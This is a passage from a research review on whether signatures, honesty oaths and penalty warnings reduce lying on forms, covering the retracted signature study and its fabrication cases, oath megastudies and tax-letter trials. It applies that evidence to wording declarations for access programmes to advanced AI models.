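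The trial did not isolate the effect of placement. The tax form had a signature box at the end in every group, so the declaration added a signature rather than moving one. Taxpayers also got a randomly chosen version at each visit, and the average person filed about five returns. Any lasting effect of the declaration would have carried over into visits where the taxpayer saw another version, making the groups look more alike.

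Because every message failed regardless of its wording, Kettle and colleagues suspected that the problem was the setting. People trying to get past a pop-up may not read it. That should worry anyone designing an access portal, because an applicant clicking through a company's terms is in much the same position.

### The authors test their own finding

In the late 2010s, three researchers tried to make people more honest online by having them sign first, but it did not work. One of the three, Max Bazerman, had co-written the 2012 paper. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports the failure, and all five original authors co-wrote it.

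The paper describes five studies with 4,559 people in total. In one, participants rolled a 12-sided die twice in private and received a raffle ticket for every point they reported. Honest reports would have averaged 13. People who signed first reported an average of 14.76 and the rest 14.48, so both groups cheated a little and by about the same amount. In the other four, participants unscrambled words for money. Some of the words had no solution, so anyone who claimed to have solved more than was possible had lied. Signing first made no detectable difference in any of them, whether people signed on paper or online.

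A defender of the 2012 paper could still have said that these were different experiments, because people expect to sign a tax return but not a form about word puzzles, and lying on the puzzle form carries no risk. So the whole group repeated the first laboratory study with 1,235 people at four laboratories in Boston and Chicago. They used the same puzzles and tax form but left out the version with no signature. They preregistered the study, publishing their methods and planned analysis before collecting the data.

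Kristal and colleagues again found no effect. The two groups' reported performance differed by 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.05 in 2012, which was a very large effect for so small a change to a form. Cheating was common enough for an effect to show, since 56% of the comparison group cheated. The study was also large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect a tenth the size of the original. The researchers calculated that their data were roughly eight to twelve times more likely if the signature's placement had no effect than if it had the kind of effect they had once expected.

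Kristal and colleagues acknowledged that they could not exclude a tiny effect. They also did not test professional liars or prizes above about $50. But the original claim was about ordinary people and small sums, and their study was the fairest test of it. They also cited an earlier trial in which a British local authority compared signing at the top with signing at the bottom and found no significant difference.

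They advised practitioners to drop the technique. A local government working with Whillans had already spent six months and $15,000 worth of staff time trying to move a signature.

### How the insurance numbers gave themselves away

While preparing the replication paper, Kristal and colleagues re-examined the insurance data and found that the two groups had differed before the experiment began. The insurer's earlier odometer readings for every car averaged 75,035 miles among customers who would later sign at the bottom and 59,693 among those who would later sign at the top. A random split of more than 13,000 customers should produce nearly identical groups. The gap of about 15,000 miles was six times the effect that the original paper had claimed.

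Kristal and colleagues wondered whether the insurer had failed to assign the forms at random. They posted the data online, and a group of anonymous researchers analysed it. In August 2021 the group published its analysis with Data Colada, a blog run by the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson. The anonymous researchers concluded that someone had fabricated the data.

One clue was the distance driven, which the researchers calculated by subtracting the old reading from the new one. Most real drivers cover a moderate distance, and a few drive very little or a great deal. In this file, every distance between 0 and 50,000 miles was about equally common. The file had 1,313 customers who had driven 40,000 to 45,000 miles and 1,339 who had driven 45,000 to 50,000, but none who had driven more than 50,000. A spreadsheet produces this pattern when someone uses it to generate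 random numbers between 0 and 50,000.

The last digits of the readings were suspicious too. People often round large numbers when they write them by hand, and many of the old readings ended in 00 or 000. The new readings, which thousands of customers had supposedly written on a paper form, showed no sign of rounding. Customers were no more likely to report 17,500 than 17,498.

The oddest clue was the typeface. Half of the old readings for customers' first cars were in the font Calibri and half in Cambria, exactly 6,744 each. The Calibri customers could be paired with Cambria customers whose readings were less than 1,000 miles higher. For the 22 Calibri customers who had insured four cars, the match held for all four. The researchers ran a million simulations, and chance never made the two halves so similar. The Cambria readings also lacked the rounding found in the Calibri ones. Data Colada's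 explanation is that somebody copied half of the customers and disguised the copies by adding a random number of up to 1,000 to each reading.

If so, about half of the customers never existed, and no customer reported the new readings that produced the whole effect. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about signatures.

Dan Ariely, a behavioural scientist at Duke University, was the only one of the five authors in contact with the insurer. Data Colada wrote that it could not tell from the data who had fabricated them, and that it could have been Ariely, someone in his laboratory or someone at the insurer. Ariely has denied doing so. On 22 July 2021, before the post appeared, three of the authors asked the journal to withdraw the paper, according to a statement by one of them quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Big Study on Honesty*. The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy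 of Sciences*, retracted it that year.

### The laboratory data and the cases against two authors

The retraction did not explain why the laboratory studies had found such large effects. With about 30 people in each group, luck was a reasonable guess. But in June 2023 Data Colada's *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* argued that somebody had also tampered with the data in the first laboratory study, and that this was a different person from the one who had faked the insurance data.

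Their evidence came from the order of the rows in the study's spreadsheet. The file listed participants by group and then by ID number, but eight rows were duplicated or out of sequence, and those eight showed a huge effect in the predicted direction. Excel also records the order in which formulas were entered, and moving a row doesn't change that record. It suggested that someone had moved several of the suspicious rows by hand from one group to another, for example from the unsigned group to the group that signed at the bottom.

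Francesca Gino, then a professor at Harvard Business School, was the only author involved in collecting and analysing the data for that study. An outside firm hired by Harvard compared the published data with an earlier file from a research assistant. *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5* (Data Colada, 2023) reports that the firm could match only 90 of the 101 participants, and that the 11 it could not match included all eight ID numbers Data Colada had flagged. The firm also reported that 52% of the responses contained entries that somebody had changed "without apparent cause".

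Gino denies misconduct. She sued Harvard in 2023, and Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025, as Carapezza (2025) reported in *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*. Chavez (2026) reports in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* that a federal judge ruled against Gino on all eight claims in early November 2026, but stressed that the ruling did not decide whether she had committed misconduct. Later that month Gino asked the judge to reconsider her breach of contract claim. One of her arguments, reported by Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, is that the 2012 paper was too old under Harvard's six-year limit on such investigations. Harvard's defamation claim against her is still pending, as is its request for sanctions against her for allegedly destroying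 evidence.

Ariely remains at Duke, and said in 2024 that the university's inquiry had found no evidence that he knowingly used false data. In September 2026 another journal retracted a paper on deadlines and procrastination that he had co-written in 2002, days after Data Colada published signs of tampering in its data (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*). Ariely said that memories of the experiments and the surviving records were not enough to explain the anomalies (Ynet, *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation*). That paper was not about signatures. Data Colada has not accused Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar or Bazerman of faking anything.

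The fraud is the best-known part of this story and helps explain how the effect got published, but a form designer could ignore it and reach the same decision. By 2020, the large replication and the tests in Britain and Guatemala had all failed to find the effect. Collins, in *A default of disbelief*, argues that the exposure of the fraud distracted people from what the evidence already showed.

### Recalling the Ten Commandments

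The idea that a moral reminder works best just before temptation predates the research on signatures. Its most famous support is an experiment that Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely published in 2008, in *The Dishonesty of Honest People*. Participants tried to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school, then did a number puzzle task on which they could cheat for money. *Can Priming Legal Consequences and the Concept of Honesty Decrease Cheating* reports that cheating was widespread but moderate among those who recalled books. It reports no cheating among those who tried to recall the commandments, although none of them could remember all ten.

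Kettle and colleagues cited this kind of result as a reason to expect their declaration to work. The year after their paper came out, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published a replication in which many laboratories followed the same preregistered plan. People who had recalled the commandments cheated about as much as people who had recalled books.

The Ten Commandments are a strong reminder for many people, and they didn't help either. A form designer can therefore no longer explain the failed signature studies by saying that the theory is sound but a signature is too weak a reminder.

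Some other reminder might still work. Recalling a list of rules, such as the commandments, is also different from promising to obey them.

### A signature box for government suppliers

One result in favour of signing at the top has held up, at least in part. Companies that sell to US federal agencies through certain contracts owe the government a fee of 0.75% of those sales, and report the sales themselves on a website. In the third quarter of 2014 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the scheme, ran a trial with 18,477 vendors. Some saw the existing page, while others first had to sign a box promising that their information was "true and accurate".

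According to GSA's *Industrial Funding Fee Reports*, median reported sales were $445 higher among vendors who had to sign (95% confidence interval $87 to $803). GSA put the gain in fees for that quarter at $1.59 million, and its web page about the project, *Adding the signature box resulted in an extra $1.59 million*, still leads with that figure.

The trial was randomised, and its participants were real businesses dealing with an agency that knew who they were. They resemble a security firm applying for access to a hacking model much more than students filling in a worksheet do. GSA based the trial's design on the 2012 paper and has since added a note about the retraction, but the retraction doesn't affect GSA's own data.

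But the trial compared a signature at the top with no signature, while Kristal and colleagues compared signing at the top with signing at the bottom. If the vendors did respond to the box, a box at the end of the page might have worked just as well. So the trial is not evidence that placement matters, and the failed replications don't refute the trial.

The trial also can't show that the vendors became more honest. GSA describes its aim as reducing errors. A vendor who has just promised to be accurate may check the figures again, and the data would show the same increase in reported sales whether vendors lied less or made fewer mistakes.

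The $1.59 million also deserves some caution. A $445 rise in sales brings in only about $3.34 in fees. If half of the vendors saw the box, the total comes to around $170 for each vendor who saw it, so most of the money probably came from a fairly small number of large vendors. A few unusual accounts can change such a total a lot, and GSA's summary gives no margin of error.

Whether the effect lasted is less clear than GSA's summary suggests. The box stayed on the page for the same vendors, and their median sales were higher by $357, $619, $434 and $1,475 over the next four quarters. GSA concluded that the effect had not lasted because none of these differences was statistically significant. However, all four were positive, and the original $445 lies well inside the range of uncertainty around each of them. The effect may have faded as vendors got used to the box, or it may have continued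 at the same size in data too noisy to show it.

### What this leaves for the designer

No trustworthy experiment shows that people are more honest when they sign before answering than when they sign afterwards, and the best test found no difference. This does not show that declarations have no effect, and Kristal and colleagues wrote that they were making no claim about honour codes, oaths or honesty statements in general.

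Evidence on whether signing a declaration reduces lying is thinner and mixed. The British trial and most of the 2020 studies had no unsigned group. The dice study had one, and signing made no difference. The Guatemalan declaration had no effect, and the American one may have had some. Research on oaths is more encouraging. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (2023) reports the effect in its title, and a later megastudy of 21 oaths found that the effect depends on what people promise.

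An AI company can therefore choose where to place the signature on other grounds. A warranty that the information on a form "is true and correct in all respects" belongs at the end, because applicants can then vouch for answers they have already given, whereas at the top they can only promise to answer truthfully. OpenAI loses no measurable deterrence by putting the warranty at the end.

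## Choosing the words: oaths and pledges

Moving the signature makes no measurable difference, but changing the promise people sign can. Researchers have tested many honesty oaths, or pledges, mostly in games where people earn a little more by misreporting something. Some reduced lying, others had no effect, and one may have increased cheating in a university exam.

### Twenty-one oaths in a tax game

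The largest test is a megastudy, a single experiment that compares many treatments. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) recruited 21,506 people in the UK and the US and gave each either one of 21 oaths or no oath. A panel of 44 researchers had proposed, rated and chosen the wordings. The paper's 42 authors include Mazar and Ariely, who co-wrote the retracted 2012 paper on signatures, and economists whose own experiments had found that pledges don't work.

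Participants earned money on an online sorting task and then reported how much they had made. They paid 35% of their reported income as tax, which went to the Red Cross, and kept all of any income they hid, so hiding a pound gained them 35 pence. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* describes this payoff rule for a version of the same game. *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* (Young, 2025) reports that lying had no repercussions. Even so, only about a quarter of participants under-reported their income, and almost a third of those declared no income at all.

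Ten of the 21 oaths raised tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The other 11 had no detectable effect. If none of the oaths had really worked, luck would have produced about one significant result, so the overall finding is solid. Young gives examples from both groups:

| What the oath emphasised | Result |
|---|---|
| Being honest when reporting income from this particular task | Best of all: lost tax fell from 21% to 11.6% |
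| A report is either honest or it is not | More honest |
| Lying leaves less money for the Red Cross | More honest |
| "I am an honest person" | No effect |
| "Honesty fosters trust in society" | No effect |
| The guilt a liar would feel, or the damage to self-image | No effect |

(The drop in lost tax is slightly larger than 8.5 points, presumably because lost tax and compliance are different measures.)

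All but one of the oaths combined a statement like these with the same basic promise to provide honest information. The researchers think the successful oaths worked because they were clear and specific, which made it harder for people to justify a lie to themselves. That seems plausible, since someone who rounds their income down can still sincerely agree that they are an honest person, but can't easily agree that they are reporting this income honestly.

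People who typed out the winning oath were slightly more honest than people who ticked a box beside it. The same was true of an oath about personal responsibility, but typing did not help with every oath. Oaths also worked slightly better immediately before participants reported their income than before they started the task. The failed studies of signature placement compared signing just before a report with signing just after it, so they do not contradict this result.

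Neither experts nor laypeople accurately predicted which oaths would work best, although the experts came closer. Specialists in dishonesty had selected all 11 of the oaths that failed. A lawyer or policy team choosing between drafts by instinct has no reason to expect better results.

The winning oath's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because when researchers test 21 versions and pick the best, part of the winner's margin is usually luck. A repeat would tend to show a smaller effect. The broad difference between specific and vague oaths is more reliable than the exact ranking.

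### How much to expect from an ordinary pledge

The effects were smaller in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which reports seven preregistered online studies with 7,566 people in the UK, Mexico and the US. Participants rolled a die in private, or silently chose one of six shapes before learning what each was worth, and then reported the result. Higher reports earned larger bonuses, at most £4 in total. Those in the oath groups first had to type, without pasting, a promise that the information they were providing was true.

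Across the seven studies, the oath had a small effect, reducing dishonesty by 0.13 standard deviations. In one of the British studies, where the effect was stronger than average, honest reports would have averaged 3.5. People without an oath averaged 4.38 and people under oath 4.15, so the oath removed about a quarter of the exaggeration. An earlier analysis that pooled published and unpublished experiments had put the average effect at 0.24, but it also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published.

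The researchers write in their discussion that the oath increased dishonesty in one of the American studies, but their figures don't really support this. The average report was 4.69 under oath and 4.64 without it. The odds of a higher report were 16% greater under oath, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 18% lower to 65% higher. That study gave each person only one chance to lie and had a smaller sample than most of the others, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

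The oath helped about half as much (0.07 standard deviations) when participants shared their winnings with a partner, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. This matters for access programmes because applicants usually sign for an employer. Their colleagues also benefit if the application succeeds, and a lie that helps colleagues may be easier to excuse.

### Declarations that changed nothing

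*Commitment requests do not affect truth-telling in laboratory and online experiments* (Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues, 2024) tested two declarations much like those that companies already use. One group acknowledged "the principles of ethically sound behavior". Another declared that they would not violate the rules in the instructions, and read that breaking them could lead to exclusion from future experiments. A third group signed nothing. Later, a computer drew a number from one to six for each person, who earned €5 for reporting a five and nothing for any other number.

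Among the 691 people who had not drawn a five and so could gain by lying, 32.5% of the unsigned group lied, compared with 31.1% of those who signed the ethics declaration and 31.3% of those who signed the declaration about rules. The result was the same in laboratory and online sessions. The researchers also found no sign that people who dislike being told what to do reacted by cheating more.

This study was too small to contradict the megastudy, though their results appear to conflict. With around 230 people in each group, the margin of error on each difference is roughly eight or nine points in either direction, so the study could have missed a real effect as large as the megastudy's.

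The wording may also explain the result. The ethics declaration is about as vague as the oaths that failed in the megastudy. The rules declaration sounds more concrete, but it doesn't mention reporting a number, and participants signed it before they had seen the rules. They then spent 15 minutes on a survey about inheritance tax before the game began. Applicants who accept a company's policies by ticking a box beside a link can also be agreeing to rules they haven't read.

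Another possible explanation is that the computer recorded each draw and participants could have guessed this. Cagala and colleagues mention a separate online experiment in which a promise cut dishonesty by about 8 percentage points when nobody could observe the lie, but made no significant difference when someone could. People who lie even though they might be seen may be harder to influence with a promise.

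In an early draft of this research, Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke reported that a moral declaration made people more honest while a threatening one made them less honest. After referees raised concerns about statistical power, the team redesigned and preregistered the experiment, and both effects disappeared. This is a reason to be cautious about small studies reporting that a clever phrase transformed behaviour.

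### The exam that may have backfired

The same three economists also ran a field experiment in undergraduate exams. Some students signed a declaration that they would not use unauthorised materials or give or accept unauthorised help. To detect copying, the researchers checked whether students sitting next to each other gave more similar multiple-choice answers than students who were not neighbours.

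In the draft of *Does Commitment to a No-Cheating Rule Affect Academic Cheating?*, Rincke, Cagala and Glogowsky (2019) reported that students copied more after signing, and that weaker students accounted for the increase. They offered two explanations: some students resented being asked to sign, and the request weakened the social norm against cheating.

The published version, *Detecting and Preventing Cheating in Exams* (Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke, 2024), reports that at least 7.7% of neighbouring pairs had copied under ordinary supervision and that close monitoring eliminated the cheating. In their laboratory paper, the economists describe the declaration's effect more cautiously than the draft did, saying that it did not reduce cheating and "may even backfire" because it can change what students believe about their classmates' honesty.

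The declaration failed and may have done harm, though one field experiment isn't enough to show that declarations generally do harm. Still, the suggested mechanism is worth taking seriously. A student who has never thought about copying might conclude from the form that many others do it. Likewise, a small security firm that has to swear its certificates are genuine might conclude that its competitors fake theirs.

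The exam result also counts against the idea that specific wording is enough. The declaration named the forbidden acts, and every student knew what they meant. But students already knew the rule, so repeating it may have told them nothing useful. The oath that worked best in the tax game, by contrast, tied honesty to one report that people were about to make.

### Who changes their answer under oath

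Averages don't show which people an oath affects. Much of the evidence on that comes from a group around the French economist Nicolas Jacquemet. In the tax experiments in *Who'll stop lying under oath?* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019), volunteers earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with a 35% tax going to the conservation charity WWF. Before some of the sessions, a member of staff met each person alone and, using a form with a university logo, invited them to swear on their honour to tell the truth throughout. They were free to refuse, but almost nobody did.

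In the first experiment, with 129 people, the average share of income declared rose from 49.0% without the oath to 63.2% with it. The researchers then divided people by how much they had declared:

| Share of income declared | Without oath | With oath |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10% | 20.6% of people | 16.7% |
| 10% to 90% | 49.2% | 31.8% |
| More than 90% | 30.1% | 51.5% |

The oath mostly worked on people who would have told a partial lie. Many of them declared everything, whereas they might have lied only a bit less if the oath had simply made each hidden euro more uncomfortable. In the group without an oath, partial liars took a median of 85 seconds to decide, against 51 for those who declared almost nothing and 44 for those who declared almost everything. Jacquemet and colleagues conclude that partial liars hadn't made up their minds, and that the oath settled the matter for them.

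They also conclude that the oath does not affect committed liars, which is slightly too strong. The share of people declaring almost nothing fell a little in both experiments, and the first, with about 65 people in each group, was too small to detect a modest change. But any effect on committed liars was clearly smaller than the effect on the undecided.

A larger experiment shows that an oath bothers some people very little. In *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, Jacquemet, James and colleagues (2021) asked 1,366 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to flip a coin ten times and report the number of heads. The workers earned 10 cents for each head they reported. The researchers first asked about half of them to swear on their honour to answer truthfully, and all but two agreed.

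An honest worker gets ten heads about once in a thousand attempts. Without the oath, 17.8% of workers reported ten, and with it 12.9% did. That is a real improvement, though it also means that about one worker in eight swore to be truthful and then told a lie that was almost impossible to believe. The oath did not significantly reduce shirking either. In both groups around 40% of workers answered too quickly to have flipped a coin at all. (They did spend about 30 seconds longer on the rest of the survey, so the oath may have made them more careful.)

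After the workers who had not taken the oath reported their coin flips, the survey unexpectedly asked whether they would swear that the number was true, and told them that they would be paid either way. Ten percent declined. They had reported 8.5 heads on average, compared with 6.08 among those who swore, so the question identified many liars. But of the 122 workers who had claimed ten heads, who were the most obvious liars, about 79 (nearly two-thirds) swore that it was true, even though they would have been paid if they had refused.

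### Lies that seem to hurt nobody

Oaths fail to deter some lies because the liar sees no victim. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* with 130 students at a leading French business school. Each student saw the result of a die roll and sent a message about it to another person, who used the message to choose a number. In one round, a successful lie earned the student an extra 30 cents and cost the other person €1.50. In another, it earned both of them an extra €3.

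The oath lowered the overall share of dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, a result that is only weakly significant (p = 0.070, one-sided test). The effect differed greatly between the rounds. Without the oath, about a third of students told the lie that hurt the other person, and the oath cut that share by 70%. Nearly four in five told the lie that benefited both people without the oath, and the oath reduced that share by only 14%, which could be chance.

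The harmless lie also paid the student ten times as much as the other, so the experiment can't show whether the oath failed because nobody was hurt or because the temptation was greater. Either explanation would count against relying on an oath in an access form. A consultant who falsely claims that all the firm's freelancers have passed background checks probably sees the lie as a harmless shortcut to work that will protect clients, and access is worth far more to the consultant than €3.

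Students who lied under oath reported being less happy afterwards than students who told the truth. Without the oath, liars and truth-tellers were about equally happy. This fits the idea that an oath makes lying more unpleasant. However, those who lied under oath were the students it had failed to stop, and they may have differed from the others to begin with.

The instructions in this experiment used the words "lie" and "truth" because, in earlier work by some of the same researchers, an oath had little effect without them. When the instructions avoided those words, the oath reduced harmful lies only from 41.7% to 36.7%, but when they called a lie a lie, it reduced them from 35.7% to 16.7%. Each version had only about 60 participants, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the pattern fits the megastudy. People seem to need a clear label for what they are about to do, and a form that asks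 them to "provide accurate information" does not give them one.

### Signing more than once

An applicant may sign once and then use the model for a year, or sign the same text at every renewal. Experiments on repeated lying are somewhat reassuring about signing once, but they covered only a very short period. In the second tax experiment by Jacquemet's group, 87 people each declared the same income five times in a row, and one declaration, chosen at random, counted. Those who had sworn a single oath at the start declared 60.1% of their income on average, compared with 43.0% for the rest, and 40.5% of them complied fully in all five rounds, compared with 13.3%. In the seven-study paper, which used up to ten rounds, the researchers found no consistent change in dishonesty from round to round.

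These experiments each took place within an hour or so, and none asked people to sign the same words until they became routine. The nearest field evidence is the US government's signature box for suppliers, but its later results were too noisy to show whether the effect had faded.

It probably makes sense for a company to ask for a fresh statement when something changes, such as a new client or project, instead of repeating a general promise at each login. People who click through the same box every month may well stop reading it. In the megastudy, oaths worked slightly better when people took them just before reporting, which also supports this approach. But no experiment has compared the two schedules.

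### From a tax game to an access form

The most obvious difference is the size of the prize, since a lie in these experiments earned between a few pence and a few pounds. The earlier consultant example assumed that signing a declaration would add $300 to the consultant's lying cost, and nothing in the oath experiments supports a figure that large. They show only that a good oath can outweigh a temptation of a few euros for people who were already close to being honest. Lying costs may grow with the stakes, as the experiments pooled by Abeler and colleagues suggest, but those experiments also involved small sums.

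Timing is another difference, and perhaps a more important one. The coin-flippers swore before they knew anything about the task or what a lie would earn, and Jacquemet's tax volunteers swore before learning what their experiment involved. An applicant for a hacking model knows what is on offer, and a dishonest one has usually decided what to claim before opening the form, so the oath has to reverse a decision already made.

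None of the studies recruited people who had come intending to deceive. The volunteers signed up for a small payment and only then found they had a chance to cheat. Because people choose whether to apply to a trusted-access programme, those with harmful aims may make up a much larger share of applicants than of the population.

In several of the experiments, people could also refuse without penalty. The French volunteers, for example, could decline the oath and still take part. According to the psychological theory behind the procedure, people feel more bound by commitments they make freely. But an applicant who won't sign an access form usually gets no access. That could weaken the promise's effect on honest people, and it certainly removes the screening effect seen among the coin-flippers.

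Who presents the oath may also matter. The tax oath used by Jacquemet's group was as vague as any of the oaths that failed in the megastudy, yet it raised compliance by about 14 points in the first experiment, more than any of the megastudy's oaths. A staff member presented it face to face, in private, on an official-looking form. The groups were also small, which tends to exaggerate reported effects. An online portal can't reproduce that meeting. For the most sensitive tiers, a company could have an employee read the key statements to the applicant on a video call, though nobody has tested whether this would help with access to AI models.

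Of the applicant types described earlier, the evidence applies best to legitimate applicants who exaggerate. They resemble the partial liars in the tax game, who were undecided and had an excuse ready. The evidence may also apply to honest but careless applicants, since a pledge seems to make some people take more time. The closest comparison for criminals and state-backed groups is the coin-flippers who swore falsely when they could have refused without penalty, but those people risked nothing and stood to gain only a dollar. Someone using a stolen or purchased account never sees the declaration.

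### Two declarations for an access programme

A company could write something like this, and many organisations do:

> I support the safe and responsible use of AI. I understand that trust depends on honesty, and I am applying in good faith.

An honest applicant can sign this statement without learning anything. So can the consultant who has not checked the freelancers but probably does support responsible use. The statement resembles the oaths about character and social trust that failed in the megastudy, and the ethics declaration under which cheating was 31.1%, compared with 32.5% without it. It also gives a reviewer nothing to check, though it is unlikely to do much harm.

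A more specific version would sit beside the question about staff:

> I have checked our records for everyone who will use this access, including freelancers. Each of them has passed a background check. If even one has not, this statement is a lie. Other organisations could be attacked through an account we failed to protect.
>
> ☐ This is true. ☐ I cannot confirm this. Please consider us for a lower tier.

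Most of these choices have some support. The declaration uses the word "lie" and names the exact fact, as the winning oath did, so it can't be stretched to cover "nearly everyone". The sentence about other organisations replaces the Red Cross as the concrete victim, which might make a false answer seem less harmless. Applicants would also have to check the records before signing, which would catch honest mistakes even if it made nobody more honest.

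The option to say no is based on the behavior of the coin-flippers, many of whom indirectly admitted a lie when they lost nothing by admitting it. Here, applicants who say no give up a higher tier, so fewer people would use the option, but they still get something better than rejection. If a company rejected everyone who ticked the second box, applicants would soon learn to tick the first.

Having applicants type the key sentence might help a little, although they can now ask an AI agent to fill in the whole form. Five typed statements would probably be worse than one or two, because people skim long forms. It would be sensible to use them for important facts that the company can't check itself. A statement about API keys is unnecessary, because Anthropic already polices those with software.

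There is less evidence that this approach works for statements of purpose. "We will test only systems whose owners have authorised it in writing" is specific, but it is a promise about future conduct, and the oaths in these experiments mostly covered reports that people were about to make. The exam declaration is the closest parallel, since it was also a promise to obey a known rule later, and it didn't reduce cheating. It might be better to ask applicants to name the first system they plan to test and the person who authorised the test. An exaggerating consultant would find it harder to invent those details than to make a false general promise, and a reviewer could telephone the person named.

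## Warning applicants about penalties and checks

Unlike an oath, which appeals to the signer's conscience, a warning relies on fear. The best-known example is the declaration on many US government forms that the answers are true "under penalty of perjury". Copying those words onto a private form would not give it legal force, but an AI company can tell applicants that it checks their answers and what it will do if it finds a lie. In the rule used for the consultant and the criminal, a warning can raise p, the applicant's estimate of the chance of being caught, or F, the penalty.

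### Nobody seems to have tested the perjury sentence

The obvious way to test the perjury sentence is to give half of a large group a form that includes it and the other half the same form without it. No such experiment appears to have been published, although many forms use the sentence. The closest tests add a different penalty sentence to an otherwise identical text.

In the online part of their German study, Cagala and colleagues tested two versions of a declaration in which people promised to follow the rules. One version also threatened exclusion from future experiments. Neither changed how many people cheated. However, the threat was weak, because the instructions made pay depend only on the number a person reported, and exclusion meant losing the chance to earn about €13 in a later session.

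A much larger study tested a warning about a penalty that the authority could easily impose. Zhang, Hemmeter and colleagues (2020) worked with the US Social Security Administration on a trial with 50,000 people who received Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for elderly or disabled people with low incomes. Recipients must report any wages, because wages reduce the benefit. Some received a plain letter about this duty, while others received one that also warned that "we can stop your SSI payments" if they deliberately failed to report. The US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences published the wording.

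According to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Using evidence to improve government efficiency through timely wage reporting*, people who received any letter were 34% more likely to report earnings over the next three months, and they reported about 75% more money. But the sentence about penalties had no systematic effect. An official letter about recipients' wages may have been enough on its own, either because it reminded them of a duty they had forgotten or because it made them feel watched.

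A warning about prison for perjury might deter lying better than a warning about losing a benefit, but nobody has evidence that it does.

### A crime warning on an insurance claim

The closest field evidence on a signed form comes from a randomised trial with four insurers in Quebec. CrimeSolutions' *Deterrent-Letter Project* summarises the trial, which Etienne Blais and Jean-Luc Bacher published in 2007 and which covered 765 claims for thefts from homes. One group of claimants received a letter, by post or by hand, warning that the insurer would prosecute anyone who exaggerated. To make sure they took in the warning, the insurers also summarised it on the claim form, which claimants had to sign. The summary mentioned that padding a claim was a crime under the Canadian Criminal Code.

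Claims averaged 5.16% of the value of the insured goods among people who received the warning and 5.81% among the rest. The average claim was $2,469.73 with the warning, about 11% lower than the $2,780.84 average without it.

That is a worthwhile saving for an insurer, but the trial can't show how much the form's sentence about crime contributed. The letter also described the penalties and appealed to the social norm against exaggeration, and a loss adjuster sometimes delivered it in person. Smaller claims also don't necessarily mean fewer lies, since a nervous but honest claimant might leave out a stolen camera whose receipt was missing. The published summary gives an average of $3,105.50 for all claims, which is higher than the average in either group. The figures must come from different sets of claims or different calculations, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

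The claimants were also easy to threaten. Their average age was 43, 88% owned their homes, and the insurer knew where they lived.

### Tax letters

Tax authorities have run far more of these trials than anyone else. *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2025) pooled the results. Without any message, about a quarter of the taxpayers in these studies complied. A simple reminder raised that share by 2.7 percentage points. Adding an appeal to tax morale, such as fairness or what taxes pay for, raised it by another 1.4 points, while adding a threat of audits or penalties instead raised it by another 3.2. A threatening letter would therefore raise compliance from about 25% to about 31%.

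An earlier version of the analysis by Antinyan and Asatryan also found that the effects were weaker in the long run and that selective reporting had somewhat inflated them. The messages worked better on late payers, but being late with a debt the authority already knows about is quite different from inventing a fact on a form.

An Austrian experiment came closer to separating the threat of detection from other messages. Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler (2009), in *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field*, varied the text of letters to households that seemed to be evading the television licence fee. Any letter had a strong effect. A letter that stressed the high risk of detection worked better, while appeals to morality did not improve on the ordinary letter. The research network J-PAL puts the net revenue at €15 per letter. Because letters cost so little, an authority can profit from them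 even if most recipients ignore them.

A threat of checks made some Minnesota taxpayers more compliant but high earners less so. In 1995 the state wrote to 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers to say that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod report in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* that people on low and middle incomes then paid more than a comparison group, relative to the year before. The effect was much stronger among those with more opportunity to evade, such as farmers and the self-employed. But the income reported by high earners fell sharply compared with that of high earners who received no letter.

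Most of these high earners already used professional tax preparers, so the letter had not simply prompted them to hire one. Joel Slemrod suggested, in the University of Michigan's *Tax time brings out procrastinators and evaders*, that some of them might have treated the audit as a negotiation and opened "with a low bid", expecting to settle for more later. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998) built a similar model in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

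An access form could encourage firms to overstate their answers if reviewers merely correct the overstatements they find. A firm that knows this may as well overstate and see what gets through. Anthropic's seven-day retry is fair to someone who uploaded the wrong certificate, but it also lets a dishonest applicant try again every week. A company could keep the quick retry for missing evidence and make people wait much longer after a false answer.

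### What Danish taxpayers did not lie about

An experiment with Denmark's tax authority shows which statements people falsify. The authority thoroughly audited one random group of taxpayers and did not audit a matching group. In April 2008, it sent letters to two thirds of the employees in both groups. Half of these letters said it would audit the recipient's next return, and the other half said it would audit half of the people in the recipient's group.

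In the audits, evasion depended heavily on whether a third party also reported the income. Employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the Danish tax authority, and evasion on this income was a small fraction of 1%, compared with roughly 40% on income that only the taxpayer reported. The letters led people to report more of the income that only they reported, but made no difference to income that third parties reported, where there was almost nothing left to correct.

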